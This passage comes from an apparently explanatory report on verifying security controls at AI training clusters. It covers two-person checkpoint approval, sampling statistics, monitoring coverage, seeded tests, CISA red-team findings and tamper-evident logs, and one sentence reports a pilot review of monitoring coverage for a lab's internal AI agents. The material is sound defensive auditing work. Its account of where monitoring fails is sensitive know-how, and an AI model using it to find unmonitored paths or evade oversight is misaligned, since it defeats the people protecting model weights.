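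The strongest evidence also requires the most access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that access to technical information improves the quality of an audit but increases the security risk. An auditor's account that can query every storage system is another valuable target for attackers. Having the auditor watch an engineer run the query is often a sensible compromise.

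### Checking that an exported list is complete

Before drawing a sample of checkpoint reads to test, the auditor needs the population, meaning the complete set of reads. Suppose the auditor asks for every read of a checkpoint in the past year, and the provider sends a spreadsheet with 4,000 rows. If the spreadsheet omits the reads nobody approved, every test of the remaining rows will pass.

The auditor should take the list of reads from the storage system and look for the approval that matches each one. A sample from the list of approvals cannot include a read that skipped the approval process, because everything on that list has an approval.

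Several checks can then show whether the list is complete:

- *The query.* The auditor reads the filters that produced the list. A filter that removes automated accounts, for example, would hide every read by the job scheduler.
- *The count.* An engineer counts the reads in the storage system while the auditor watches, and the total should match the number of rows.
- *Items from another source.* The scheduler's records identify jobs that resumed from a checkpoint. The auditor picks some of those jobs and looks for the corresponding reads in the list.
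- *Gaps.* A week without any reads is suspicious if the cluster was busy that week, and so is a break in the record numbers.
- *The auditor's own reads.* If the list extends to the day of the tests, the dummy checkpoint should be in it.

Tracing items from another source is the most powerful of these checks, provided the source is independent. Two reports drawn from the same database will agree even if both lack the same entry. To check a server inventory, the auditor can use purchase records, the addresses that respond on the network, or a walk along the racks. If a server is missing from the inventory, every later check that starts from the inventory will miss it too.

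All of this assumes that nobody altered the storage system's log before the export, which an auditor needs other methods to establish.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

AI developers already offer some evidence of this kind. Gomez and colleagues note that developers obtain SOC 2 and ISO certifications and typically disclose them through trust centres, which are web pages where customers can find or request security documents. The type of document determines what it proves about the two-person rule.

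A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether a company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of a single date. A reader can learn from it that the two-person rule was in place and looked adequate on that date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly six to twelve months. To test the two-person rule, the accountant would normally sample reads from the whole period and check them for the approvals.

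The most informative part of a Type 2 report is usually the table of tests and results, which shows how the accountant tested each control. For one control the accountant may have "inspected the policy", and for another matched 25 access records with their approvals. The table also lists deviations, which are sampled items where the control did not work as described. The accountant can give a favourable overall opinion despite some deviations, so a reader who stops at the opinion may miss them. Companies often cover the months after the report's period with a "bridge letter", which is only their own statement that nothing important has changed.

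An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's management system, meaning how it identifies security risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility for them and corrects faults. A certification body audits the company in two stages, returns for a smaller audit at least once a year and repeats the full audit every three years. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, and the company records which apply and why in a "statement of applicability".

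The certificate therefore adds some assurance that a working control will have an owner and a regular review, which the storage engineer's undocumented alert lacked. Its auditors look at how controls operate, but the certificate contains no test results, so someone who has only the certificate can't tell whether anyone tried to read a checkpoint without a second person's approval. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor the SOC 2 criteria specifically require two-person approval for checkpoints, so a company without that rule could legitimately hold both an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report.

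### How much a clean sample proves

Checking 4,000 reads by hand takes a long time, so auditors usually test a sample. If a share *p* of all reads lacks an approval, a read chosen at random has one with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* randomly chosen reads all have one is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An auditor who wants 95% confidence needs this chance to be no more than 5% at the deviation rate in question. Solving for *n* gives

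*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a deviation rate of 5% the answer is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items, all of them clean.

| Items tested, all clean | Deviation rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | Above about 11% |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

When every sampled item is clean, dividing 3 by the sample size roughly gives the highest failure rate compatible with the sample at 95% confidence. "95% confidence" means that if 5% of the reads lacked an approval, the auditor would draw 59 clean ones less than one time in twenty. Accountants commonly test about 25 items for a control that operates daily or more often. With 4,000 reads, a clean sample of 25 is still compatible with up to about 450 unapproved reads at the same confidence level.

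The formula holds only if the auditor picks the items at random from a complete list, not if the provider chooses which 59 to show. An auditor who finds one deviation needs a sample of 93 to support the conclusion that 59 clean items would have supported. Finding out why that read had no approval is usually more useful than enlarging the sample, because the cause may affect many other reads. Small populations require fewer items. If there are only 200 reads in total, 51 clean ones rule out a deviation rate of 5%.

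Sampling is good at detecting failures that are routine or last a long time. Suppose an engineer disabled the approval check for two months of the year, and staff kept reading checkpoints at their usual rate without approvals. About a sixth of the year's reads would be deviations, and a random sample of 25 reads would miss all of them only about 1% of the time.

Random sampling works very badly for finding a single gap. Suppose one server among 10,000 lacks a protection that all the others have. A random sample of 59 servers has a 0.59% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to inspect 9,500 servers. An attacker can find the same server by scanning the network, and may need only that one to get in. A sample of 59 with no failures is good evidence that most servers have the protection, but that is little reassurance if an attacker can steal the weights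 through the one that lacks it.

Auditors are more likely to find gaps if they also check items they have reason to worry about. NIST calls a representative sample "basic coverage" and uses "focused coverage" for a sample that adds specific items important to the question. On the training cluster, those items would include the backup storage and any recently repaired server. This helps with gaps the auditor can anticipate, but it will probably miss a server that everyone has forgotten.

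Auditors don't need to sample events for some automated controls. If one central setting requires a second approval on all the storage systems, the auditor can test the setting thoroughly once and then check that nobody changed it during the year. If staff configure each machine separately, or if people carry out the control themselves, the auditor can infer little from a single test about other machines or other occasions.

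### Checking every machine

An auditor can query all 10,000 servers instead of sampling them. A script reads the relevant settings from each server, compares them with the required values and lists the servers that differ, including the unprotected one. Once the script exists, running it on 10,000 servers takes little more staff time than running it on a sample of 59.

Such a query can still give a clean result when the control has failed. It reaches only the machines in its inventory, and it may treat a server that doesn't answer as one that passed. It may also check the wrong thing. Reading the settings on each network's servers could show that they are all correct and still miss the technician's cable between the management and office networks, whereas trying to reach the management network from an office computer would expose the cable. To test the script, the auditor can have an engineer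 deliberately misconfigure one harmless server and see whether it appears in the results.

FedRAMP 20x, the successor to Rev5, relies on this kind of check. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that automated validation could continuously perform most of a security assessment for "simple cloud-native services" if providers no longer had to write a narrative for every control. Key security indicators replace those narratives. Each indicator is a short statement of something a secure service does, and FedRAMP links it to several SP 800-53 controls. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider automatically tests and validates changes throughout deployment.

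A preview version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* had providers describe, for each indicator, which resources they would validate, what machines and people would each check, and how often. An assessor can use these details to ask whether the checks cover the whole population. Under the February 2026 beta rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, providers had to keep validating their indicators, and assessors regularly assessed whether the validation programme was effective and complete.

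The assessor's part is essential because the provider runs the queries. Without it, daily automated results would just be more frequent exports from the provider. The provider also helps define what counts as secure. FedRAMP proposed to define persistent validation as checking that resources operate securely "as expected by the goals and objectives outlined by the provider". As with the list of actions that need two people, a provider could do well by setting goals that are too modest.

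There is little evidence so far on how the approach works in practice. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions in the second phase of its pilot. It granted the first authorisations of that phase on 6 March 2026 and had authorised six more providers by 27 April. FedRAMP concluded that providers can integrate automated validation into their existing tools, and that the indicators adapt easily to higher levels of security. However, FedRAMP was judging its own small pilot, and the number of authorisations doesn't measure how many faults the automated checks missed. The assessment firm Schellman says machine-readable documentation is the biggest bottleneck for most providers moving from Rev5.

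FedRAMP's claim about automating most of an assessment may not apply to a training cluster, which is not a simple cloud-native service. A script can read storage permissions, scheduler accounts and network rules, but cables, baseboard controller firmware and technicians' behaviour are harder to check this way. An operator could still check every storage system daily for the two-person rule, which would remove the need to sample servers for that control.

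### Changes between audits and preparation for them

An audit finding can become outdated any time after the auditor leaves. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between annual audits. They expect assurance about access controls and logging to last longer than assurance about the models, because access controls and logging change more slowly. That is a reasonable argument against repeating every test each month, but infrequent tests can miss short lapses. If someone disables the approval check for 70 days, inspecting the settings on one random day of the year has a 19% chance of catching the lapse. Inspecting them on four independently chosen random days has a 57% chance, and a daily query catches the lapse within a day.

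The figures for inspections apply only if the company doesn't know when they will happen, but most audits come with weeks of notice. A company can use that time to switch on the approval rule, suspend the administrators' exemptions and ask approvers to take more care. It can also steer the auditor towards its best-run site. Staff may simply be preparing for a visit, without meaning to deceive anyone, but the auditor will still see a different system from the one that runs for the rest of the year.

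The easiest way to see how a control runs when staff aren't expecting an audit is to check records from before the audit was announced. The auditor can ask when someone last changed the approval rule and who was exempt from it three months earlier. If approvers typically took five seconds to accept a request before the announcement and two minutes after it, the earlier records are the better guide to normal practice. The auditor can also name the sampled items on the spot and ask to see their records within the hour, which leaves staff little time to create missing approvals.

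Unannounced checks make such preparation harder. An auditor with a standing right to request a query can ask for one on any morning without visiting. Surprise visits to a data centre are more awkward, because guards should be suspicious of a stranger who claims to be an auditor, and a badly timed test could interrupt a training run. The company and the auditor can agree in advance on who will confirm the auditor's identity and which systems are off limits during a run, and leave only the date open. Frequent checks also take staff time, and Gomez and colleagues warn that they create friction for development and safety teams.

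Continuous checks give the provider no audit day to prepare for, and FedRAMP promotes them partly to prevent unintended drift. Their weakness is that the provider knows exactly what the query measures. Staff can keep the approval setting on all year even if an administrator's account can still read checkpoints without approval. A daily query that checks only the setting would miss that account, but an unannounced auditor who tried to use the account to read the dummy checkpoint would discover the problem.

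## Verifying that access to training infrastructure is monitored

Two-person approval can stop an account from reading a checkpoint without permission, but it does much less to stop an engineer who gets approval and then misuses the copy, or an intruder who has taken over two employees' accounts. Monitoring should reveal such cases. A company that monitors access keeps records of who used the cluster and how, searches them for suspicious use, and has someone respond to it.

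A security plan may cover access monitoring in one sentence, such as "we log and monitor access to production systems". An auditor who asks for proof will probably see a screen of recent log entries. These are evidence only that some machines are recording something, which is a small part of the claim.

### Four stages between an access and a response

Suppose one account reads eight checkpoints within an hour, enough to set off the storage engineer's alert. Before anyone can intervene, the storage system has to record the reads, the records have to reach the company's central logging system, and a rule there has to flag them. Someone then has to look at the alert and act. If any step fails, the later ones can't make up for it.

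| Stage | What has to happen | How the auditor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The machine writes a record of the access | Make an authorised access and look for the record on that machine |
| Collection | The record reaches the central system | Compare the machine's records for a chosen hour with the central copies |
| Flagging | A rule picks out the access as suspicious | Do something the rule describes and see whether an alert appears |
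| Response | A person reviews the alert and acts | Follow the alert to the end and check what the person did |

Access records need enough detail for defenders to consider who is accessing what, from where and when, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) advises. A record that names only the job scheduler as the reader of a checkpoint doesn't show who accessed it, because the scheduler reads files for all users. The auditor can submit a job that reads the dummy checkpoint and check whether the record identifies the person who submitted the job.

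When checking the collection stage, the auditor should note both whether each record arrived and how long it took, because a record that arrives a day late is good enough for investigating a theft but too late to interrupt one.

Flagging is harder to test because the auditor first has to know which accesses should raise an alert. The Foundation for American Innovation found that AI developers and data centre operators must either treat their sites like traditional data centres or improvise their own controls, so there is no established list. The auditor and the company can write a short one, which might include bulk reads of checkpoints, firmware changes outside maintenance hours, support sessions with no matching request, and any change to the monitoring itself. For each item, the auditor checks that a rule exists, is switched on, and works. Replaying old records through a copy of the rules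 is a quick way to test whether they work, and it disturbs no one, but it tests only flagging.

### How the losses multiply

Suppose 1,000 accesses should be investigated. The machines record 95% of them, 98% of those records reach the central system, the rules flag 70% of what arrives, and staff review and act on 80% of the alerts.

| Stage | Share that passes | Accesses left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
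| Recording | 95% | 950 |
| Collection | 98% | 931 |
| Flagging | 70% | 652 |
| Response | 80% | 521 |

The company responds to about 52% of the accesses, since 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.52. These numbers are invented, but they show how the overall rate can be low even when the rate for each step is fairly high. An auditor who tested only recording and collection would find that 93% of accesses passed both steps, and might reasonably conclude that the monitoring worked well.

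Better flagging would improve the result more than better recording. Perfect recording would raise the result from 52% to 55%. Increasing the flagged share from 70% to 90% would raise the result to 67%, provided nothing else changed.

But a more sensitive rule usually flags more innocent activity too. Suppose the cluster has 100,000 accesses a month, of which 10 are malicious. A rule that flags 70% of the malicious accesses and 1% of the innocent ones produces 7 useful alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A stricter rule that flags 90% and 5% produces 9 useful alerts and about 5,000 false ones. If the extra work reduces the share of alerts that staff review from 80% to 50%, the overall result falls from 52% to 42%. An auditor who recommends a stricter rule should therefore ask who will review the additional alerts.

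Each percentage has to be calculated only from the accesses that passed the previous stage. A company might report that staff review 80% of alerts because they review 85% of 9,000 alerts from laptops and 35% of 1,000 alerts from storage. The 80% is correct for all alerts combined, but checkpoint reads trigger storage alerts, so the figure for them is 35%, which lowers the overall result to about 23%.

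### Listing every access path

An auditor needs an inventory of access paths from sources other than the monitoring team. That team knows about the systems that send it records, so its own list may omit unmonitored paths, and the auditor can't test a path that nobody has mentioned.

| Access path | Where to learn about it | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | Firewall rules; list of remote-access accounts | Person, device, machine reached, start and end |
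| Job scheduler | The scheduler's job history | Person who submitted the job, and the files it read |
| Firmware controllers | Server purchase records; a scan of the management network | Account, server and command |
| Checkpoint storage | Settings of every storage system, including backups | Account, file and amount read |
| Physical consoles | A walk through the server hall with the floor plan | Account used at the console, and who was in the room |
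| Provider support staff | Support contract; provider's list of authorised staff | A named person, the request they were working on, and their actions |
| AI agents with staff permissions | Accounts and access keys in the identity system | Which agent acted, who started it, and what it read |

Using this list, the auditor makes one harmless access through each path, or watches an engineer do it, and checks whether the central system recorded it. The auditor also notes any record that is too vague to show who made the access. If provider staff share one account called "support", for example, the record won't show which person used it. If an AI agent works under an employee's account, its actions look like the employee's, so the company should give the agent its own account.

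The systems that administer other machines deserve particular attention. In its 2023 advisory, CISA described a large organisation that did not adequately monitor such a system, even though these systems give elevated access to thousands of machines. CISA recommended treating them as high-value assets, with extra restrictions and monitoring. Baseboard controllers and the job scheduler play a similar role in a training cluster.

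An inventory shows which paths exist and which of them produce records, but not whether the rules are good or whether anyone reads the alerts. It goes out of date when someone installs a new storage system or signs a new support contract. Compiling it mainly takes time from the network, storage and facilities teams and from the provider, probably several weeks at a large site. Because the finished list shows every way into the cluster, the auditor should leave it on the company's own systems.

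### Monitoring coverage and its denominator

Monitoring coverage is the share of relevant access that the monitoring system receives and examines. In the example of 1,000 accesses, coverage is 93% if the rules run on every record that arrives. Coverage does not measure whether the company responds, so a company can truthfully report 93% coverage while acting on only 52% of the accesses that matter.

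Readers can't interpret a coverage figure without knowing what it is a share of. For example, a cluster might have 10,000 servers, each with its own baseboard controller. In one month, people and programs access the cluster 100,000 times, including 1,000 times through the controllers. If the monitoring system receives and examines every access except those through the controllers, it covers 99% of accesses but none of the 10,000 controllers.

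| What the company counts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All accesses | 99,000 of 100,000 | 99% |
| Kinds of access path | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Servers and controllers | 10,000 of 20,000 | 50% |
| Accesses through controllers | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The 99% figure helps in planning log storage, but someone worried about the management plane needs the 0% figure. A single overall percentage will nearly always mainly reflect coverage of the busiest paths, because routine jobs vastly outnumber firmware changes. The auditor should report coverage separately for each path, with the actual counts and dates.

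Monitoring coverage has to be measured against an inventory that comes from outside the monitoring system. A company that divides the records it examined by the records it received can report 100% coverage even if half its machines send nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that security metrics are specific and measurable and that managers track them, for example through monthly trends. When coverage improves, the auditor should also check whether the company began monitoring more machines or removed some from the inventory.

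Some figures count the access that monitoring was set up to examine, which can be more than the access it actually examined. CNA reported in October 2026 that METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety groups that carried out a pilot review at OpenAI, estimated that about 75 to 94% of the traffic from the company's internal agents was eligible for monitoring. The estimate covered only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as powerful.

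### Comparing records that different systems keep

Accessing a server often leaves records in several systems. When an engineer logs in, the identity system records the sign-in and the server records the session. If the engineer is in the server hall, the door system also has a badge record. An auditor can find missing records by checking whether these systems agree.

The auditor exports a week of records from each system, matches them by account, machine and time, and then tries to explain any records that don't match. Suppose the identity system has 12,000 successful sign-ins, the servers have 11,900 sessions, and 11,640 of the sign-ins match a session to within two minutes. That leaves 360 sign-ins without a session and 260 sessions without a sign-in.

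Many of the 360 may be connections that dropped before the session began, but some may come from servers that aren't recording sessions. The 260 are more worrying because someone or something used a server without going through the identity system, perhaps with an account that exists only on that server. A wrong clock can produce unmatched records of both kinds, so the auditor should check the clocks before accusing anyone.

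Auditors can check console logins against the room's badge records. If someone logged in at a console at 2 a.m. and no badge opened the door that night, either someone entered without using a badge or one of the two records is wrong. Either would be unacceptable in a room that stores model weights. A badge record doesn't prove who entered, though, because an employee can lend a badge to a colleague.

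Two sets of records also give an estimate of how many accesses both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one system recorded *a* accesses, the other recorded *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the central system has records of 900 checkpoint reads, the network equipment has traces of 800, and 720 appear in both. The central system then recorded 90% of the reads found in the network traces. If it recorded the same share of all reads, the estimated total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. The two systems together recorded 980 different reads, so about 20 are probably missing from both.

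This calculation assumes that the two systems miss reads independently. If both logs pass through the same collector, one fault can remove records from both, and the true total is then higher than the estimate and the coverage lower. Records from network switches and storage software make a good comparison because they tend to fail for different reasons. Network records can also be useful on their own. In the exercise that CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes, defenders used network traffic records to find some of the testers' activity.

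Comparing records gives strong evidence about whether accesses were recorded and those records collected over the whole period they cover, including months before anyone announced an audit. It can't reveal an access that left no trace anywhere or show that a person looked at the alerts.

Matching records is easy if every system uses the same account names and an accurate clock. But the organisation in the 2024 exercise had no central identity system for its Linux machines, so its staff had to query each one by hand. Badge and login records reveal employees' movements, so the auditor may need clearance from the company's lawyers before combining them.

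### Looking for silent machines and missing hours

A simpler check is to list the machines in the inventory that have sent no records to the central system lately. The auditor can then ask the reason for each. A machine may be out for repair, or someone may have reinstalled its operating system and forgotten to add back the program that sends its records.

The length of a logging gap that should worry an auditor depends on how often the machine normally produces records. If records arrive independently at an average of *λ* per period, the chance of a period with none is e^−*λ*. A server that averages 60 records an hour will almost never go an hour without one unless something is wrong. A baseboard controller that averages two records a day has a 13.5% chance of producing none on a given day, so about 1,350 out of 10,000 such controllers would have no records on a normal day. Real records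 come in bursts, which makes days without records even more common.

The company can solve this by having each quiet machine send a short message, often called a heartbeat, every few minutes. Three or four missed heartbeats in a row are a clear sign of trouble, regardless of the machine's usual traffic.

The auditor should also look for periods when records from many machines stopped arriving at the same time. If this happened across the whole cluster for 40 minutes, the central collector probably failed, and the auditor should check whether the machines stored their records and sent them later or lost them. Forty minutes is less than 0.1% of a month and barely affects a coverage figure, but the auditor should still use other records, such as the scheduler's job history, to see what ran during that time. Detecting deliberate deletion is a separate problem, for which companies use tamper-evident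 logs.

Machines can go unmonitored for a long time without anyone noticing. In the 2024 exercise, some of the organisation's older machines had no monitoring software, and CISA's testers stayed on them undetected for several months. These machines were still connected to the network, so comparing the network's list of active addresses with the monitoring system's list of senders would have been an easy way to find the gap.

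Once someone has written the script, this check takes very little effort and can run every day. It proves only that a machine is sending data, so a storage server that reports its disk temperature every minute but never reports a checkpoint read would pass. The check also misses machines that aren't in the inventory.

### Performing seeded test events

A seeded test event is a harmless, authorised action that the auditor performs or arranges to see whether monitoring records it and someone responds. It is the only one of these methods that tests all four stages together.

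1. The auditor agrees on the test with two or three senior people, who keep it from the monitoring staff. One of them must be reachable throughout, so that staff who suspect a real attack can find out before they halt a training run.
2. Together they write down what should happen: which record, which alert, what response and how soon.
3. The company creates a test account and a dummy checkpoint.
4. The auditor performs the action and notes the exact time.
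5. When the time limit expires, the auditor looks for the record, the central copy, the alert and the response, in that order.
6. The company tells the staff, closes any open tickets and deletes the test account.

Suppose the test account reads eight dummy checkpoints at 10:00. The storage system records the reads at once, the records reach the central system at 10:04, and an alert appears at 10:05. Nobody opens it until 9:10 the next morning, although the agreed limit was 30 minutes. Recording, collection and flagging worked, but the response came almost a day late. The company needs someone to watch the alerts rather than another monitoring product.

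Writing down the expected result before a test helps auditors avoid counting any reaction as a success, such as when a program deletes a suspicious file but nobody asks how it got there. For each test action, CISA's 2023 advisory lists where the organisation should have detected it and what defenders should have done, next to what they reported doing. Auditors of AI compute could copy that layout.

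The auditor should perform at least one event on every access path, and repeat a few at night or on a weekend, when fewer people are on duty. Seven or ten events are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but they can help find stages that don't work at all.

A failed detection test is more informative than a successful one. If the staff miss the auditor's deliberately obvious action, they would very likely miss a careful intruder doing the same thing. Catching it shows only that they could detect obvious actions of that kind, on that path, on that day.

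These tests take more of the company's effort than the script for silent machines, because staff spend hours investigating something harmless. If there are too many tests, staff may start to assume that every odd alert comes from the auditor. A responder who isolates servers could also disrupt the training run, so the written agreement should specify who may order isolation and when the test must stop.

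### Results from CISA's tests of ordinary networks

Comparable results for AI training clusters are scarce, but CISA has published results from US organisations that run essential services. Its testers first try to break in quietly. Later they take actions they intend the defenders to notice, so this phase closely resembles a series of seeded test events. The organisations in the 2023 and 2024 advisories had asked for the assessments.

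| Reported reaction | 2023 advisory | 2024 advisory |
|---|---|---|
| People reacted | 2 | At most 5 |
| Only an automatic reaction | 1 | 4 |
| No reaction | 10 | 2 |
| Missed because the alert was off | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 13 actions | 12 entries, covering 13 actions |

In the 2023 advisory, the organisation did not react to 10 of the 13 actions that the testers wanted it to notice, even though CISA described its security as mature. CISA noted that the organisation regularly commissioned its own tests and invested in fixing what they found. The testers also found no easily exploitable service among more than three million of its internet addresses. Strength in one area of security is therefore weak evidence of strength in another.

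The organisation in the 2024 advisory did better. Nine of the 12 entries include some reaction, though people were involved in at most five. The exact number is unclear because two entries include the same reaction, and the organisation didn't report noticing one of those two actions. The other four entries include only an automatic reaction, such as software removing a malicious file, which CISA said should have prompted an urgent investigation.

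The most useful entry for an auditor is the disabled alert. The organisation had a rule for exactly the action the testers performed, but someone had turned it off. When staff turned it on and the testers repeated the action, the alert appeared. Anyone who checked only a list of the organisation's rules would have found this one and might have counted it as a working control.

The two columns describe different organisations, so they don't show progress between 2023 and 2024. CISA warned that its testers couldn't see all of the organisation's responses in the later exercise, so the counts are approximate. Neither organisation ran a training cluster, and two cases are too few to establish a typical rate. They are good evidence, though, that an organisation can own monitoring tools, employ people to watch them, and still overlook actions that the testers meant it to notice.

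In early 2023, CISA ran another exercise, testing a federal civilian agency without notice. IT Pro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reported that the testers remained undetected for five months and that the agency didn't properly analyse its endpoint alerts (warnings from software on individual computers) every day. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* reported that the agency also lacked proper log collection.

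WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) summarises simultaneous tests that CISA ran on a government services organisation and a water utility, using nearly identical methods. Both organisations received alerts. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government organisation didn't respond effectively, which CISA attributed partly to a flood of unimportant alerts and partly to poor contact between the monitoring teams and the people who ran the systems. The water utility's staff isolated three affected computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes.

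An audit that checked only whether activity was flagged would have rated both organisations similarly. The utility responded quickly, but when it gave CISA a starting point inside its network to continue the test, CISA eventually gained full control there too.

### Following past alerts to their closure

Seeded events show how staff respond to a few alerts the auditor has arranged. To learn how staff handle real alerts, the auditor samples past ones and traces how each was handled from start to finish. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors sample corrective actions from earlier audits in the same way and check that the company followed them up as its policy requires.

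The auditor takes a random sample of alerts to see how staff ordinarily handle them. It makes sense to add alerts about checkpoints or the management plane, as well as any that someone closed within seconds or marked as false alarms. For each alert, the auditor finds out when it appeared, when a person first opened it, what that person examined, why they closed it, and whether any promised repair took place.

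The last group can contain real attacks. In CISA's 2026 test of the government organisation, staff closed a genuine alert as a false positive because nobody could work out who owned the server, according to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*. The analyst lacked an up-to-date list of servers and their owners. This alert would still have counted as a success in a tally of reviewed alerts, so the auditor has to read the reason for closure and judge whether it was justified.

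An alert may also be closed while the problem still exists. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes an industry report in which investigators examined the memory of computers behind 82,000 alerts and found 2,600 with active infections. Security software had marked 51% of those infected machines as "mitigated".

The 51% is a share of the infected machines, or about 1,330 of them, not a share of all closed alerts. If nearly all of the 82,000 alerts were labelled "mitigated", about 1.6% of those labels were false. If fewer were, the error rate was higher, but the article doesn't give the number of alerts with that label. The finding is a good reason for an auditor to re-examine a few machines after their alerts are closed.

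The same article reports that an average organisation receives about 450,000 alerts a year, or more than 1,200 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 13 people working full time every day of the year. Companies therefore tend to concentrate on alerts that their software rates as severe. According to the article, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert rated low or informational. It equates this to 54 missed threats a year for an average organisation, but its calculation takes 1% of 450,000, which is 4,500, so the 54 is best ignored. At the water utility, the alerts that staff acted on within minutes were rated only medium. The auditor can ask the company which alerts it never reads and check that none of them concern model weights.

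Tracing alerts reveals a good deal about the response stage but misses any access that never raised an alert. It takes perhaps an hour per alert. Because the tickets may contain details of real intrusions or of employees under suspicion, the auditor will usually have to read them on the company's premises.

An auditor has to compare the time between alert and action with the time a theft would take. The utility's slowest response, 20 minutes, would be good on most office networks. On a training cluster whose outbound traffic cannot exceed one gigabit per second, it would interrupt the theft of a one-terabyte checkpoint after about 15% of the file had left. At 100 gigabits per second, the whole file would be gone before the fastest of the three responses.

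## Checking that logs and machines have not been altered

The provider under audit usually administers the logs that serve as evidence. An administrator who copies a checkpoint without approval may also be able to delete the log entry for it. Comparing the log with other systems' records can expose the deletion, but not if the administrator controls those systems too. The auditor therefore needs to check whether anyone has changed the log since the machines wrote to it, and whether the machines run the software that the provider describes.

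Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log for cases where whoever keeps it is completely untrusted but at least one auditor is honest. They aimed to let an auditor detect whether anyone had changed or removed a record. They didn't try to stop the keeper from destroying records, because they considered that impractical.

### Write-once storage

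Write-once storage is the simplest protection. It accepts new records but blocks anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. An auditor can test it by writing a harmless record and having an administrator try to overwrite it, delete it and shorten its retention period.

In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of such products depends on their working correctly. Many enforce the rule in software on ordinary disks, so a person with full privileges and access to the disks may get around it. An intruder can also alter a record before it reaches the store. The protection is stronger if another company runs the store and the cluster's administrators can only add records to it. The auditor must still trust that company, whereas the methods below let the auditor check the log directly.

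### Hash chains

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the record produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest record and the previous hash. If *H* is the hash function and *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on are the log entries, then

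*c*₁ = *H*(*E*₁), *c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁, *E*₂), *c*₃ = *H*(*c*₂, *E*₃), …

Editing the third entry changes *c*₃ and every later hash. An auditor who wrote down *c*₈ last month can recompute it from the eight entries and will get a different value if any of them has changed.

A chain is slow to check because, to prove that it contains an entry, the provider has to supply enough data to recompute every later link. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log with 80 million events, a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that the log contains one randomly chosen event. Their own tree-based design needed 3 kilobytes.

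### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs instead of one after another. For a log of eight checkpoint reads, the provider hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₅, *h*₆, *h*₇, *h*₈ |
| Pairs | *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆, *h*₇₈ |
| Halves | *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈ |
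| Root | *R*₈ = *H*(*h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈) |

The auditor has the root and wants to know whether the sixth read is in the log. The provider sends the entry and three hashes: *h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₋₄. The auditor then:

1. hashes the entry to get *h*₆
2. combines *h*₅ and *h*₆ to get *h*₅₆
3. combines *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈ to get *h*₅₋₈
4. combines *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₈ and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, the sixth entry is in the log exactly as the provider presented it. This is an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for 2²⁰ entries, or slightly over a million. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

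The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Its specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), has experimental status. Unlike the example, it has a log put one marker byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The specification notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

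### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log with a particular root. To check that today's log still contains everything that last month's log did, the auditor also needs a consistency proof, which connects the old root to the new one.

Suppose the auditor received the root *R*₆ = *H*(*h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₆) when the log had six entries, and later receives *R*₈, the root for eight entries. The provider sends *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The auditor uses the first two to rebuild *R*₆ and all three to rebuild *R*₈. If both match the roots it received, the first six entries are the same in both versions. A provider that had altered the second entry in the meantime would need a value of *h*₁₋₄ that fits both roots, which would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

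According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million entries. The proof covers every entry that was in the log when the old root was computed, so altering even one of a million such entries makes it fail, whereas a sample of 59 approvals can rule out only a fairly high rate of failures.

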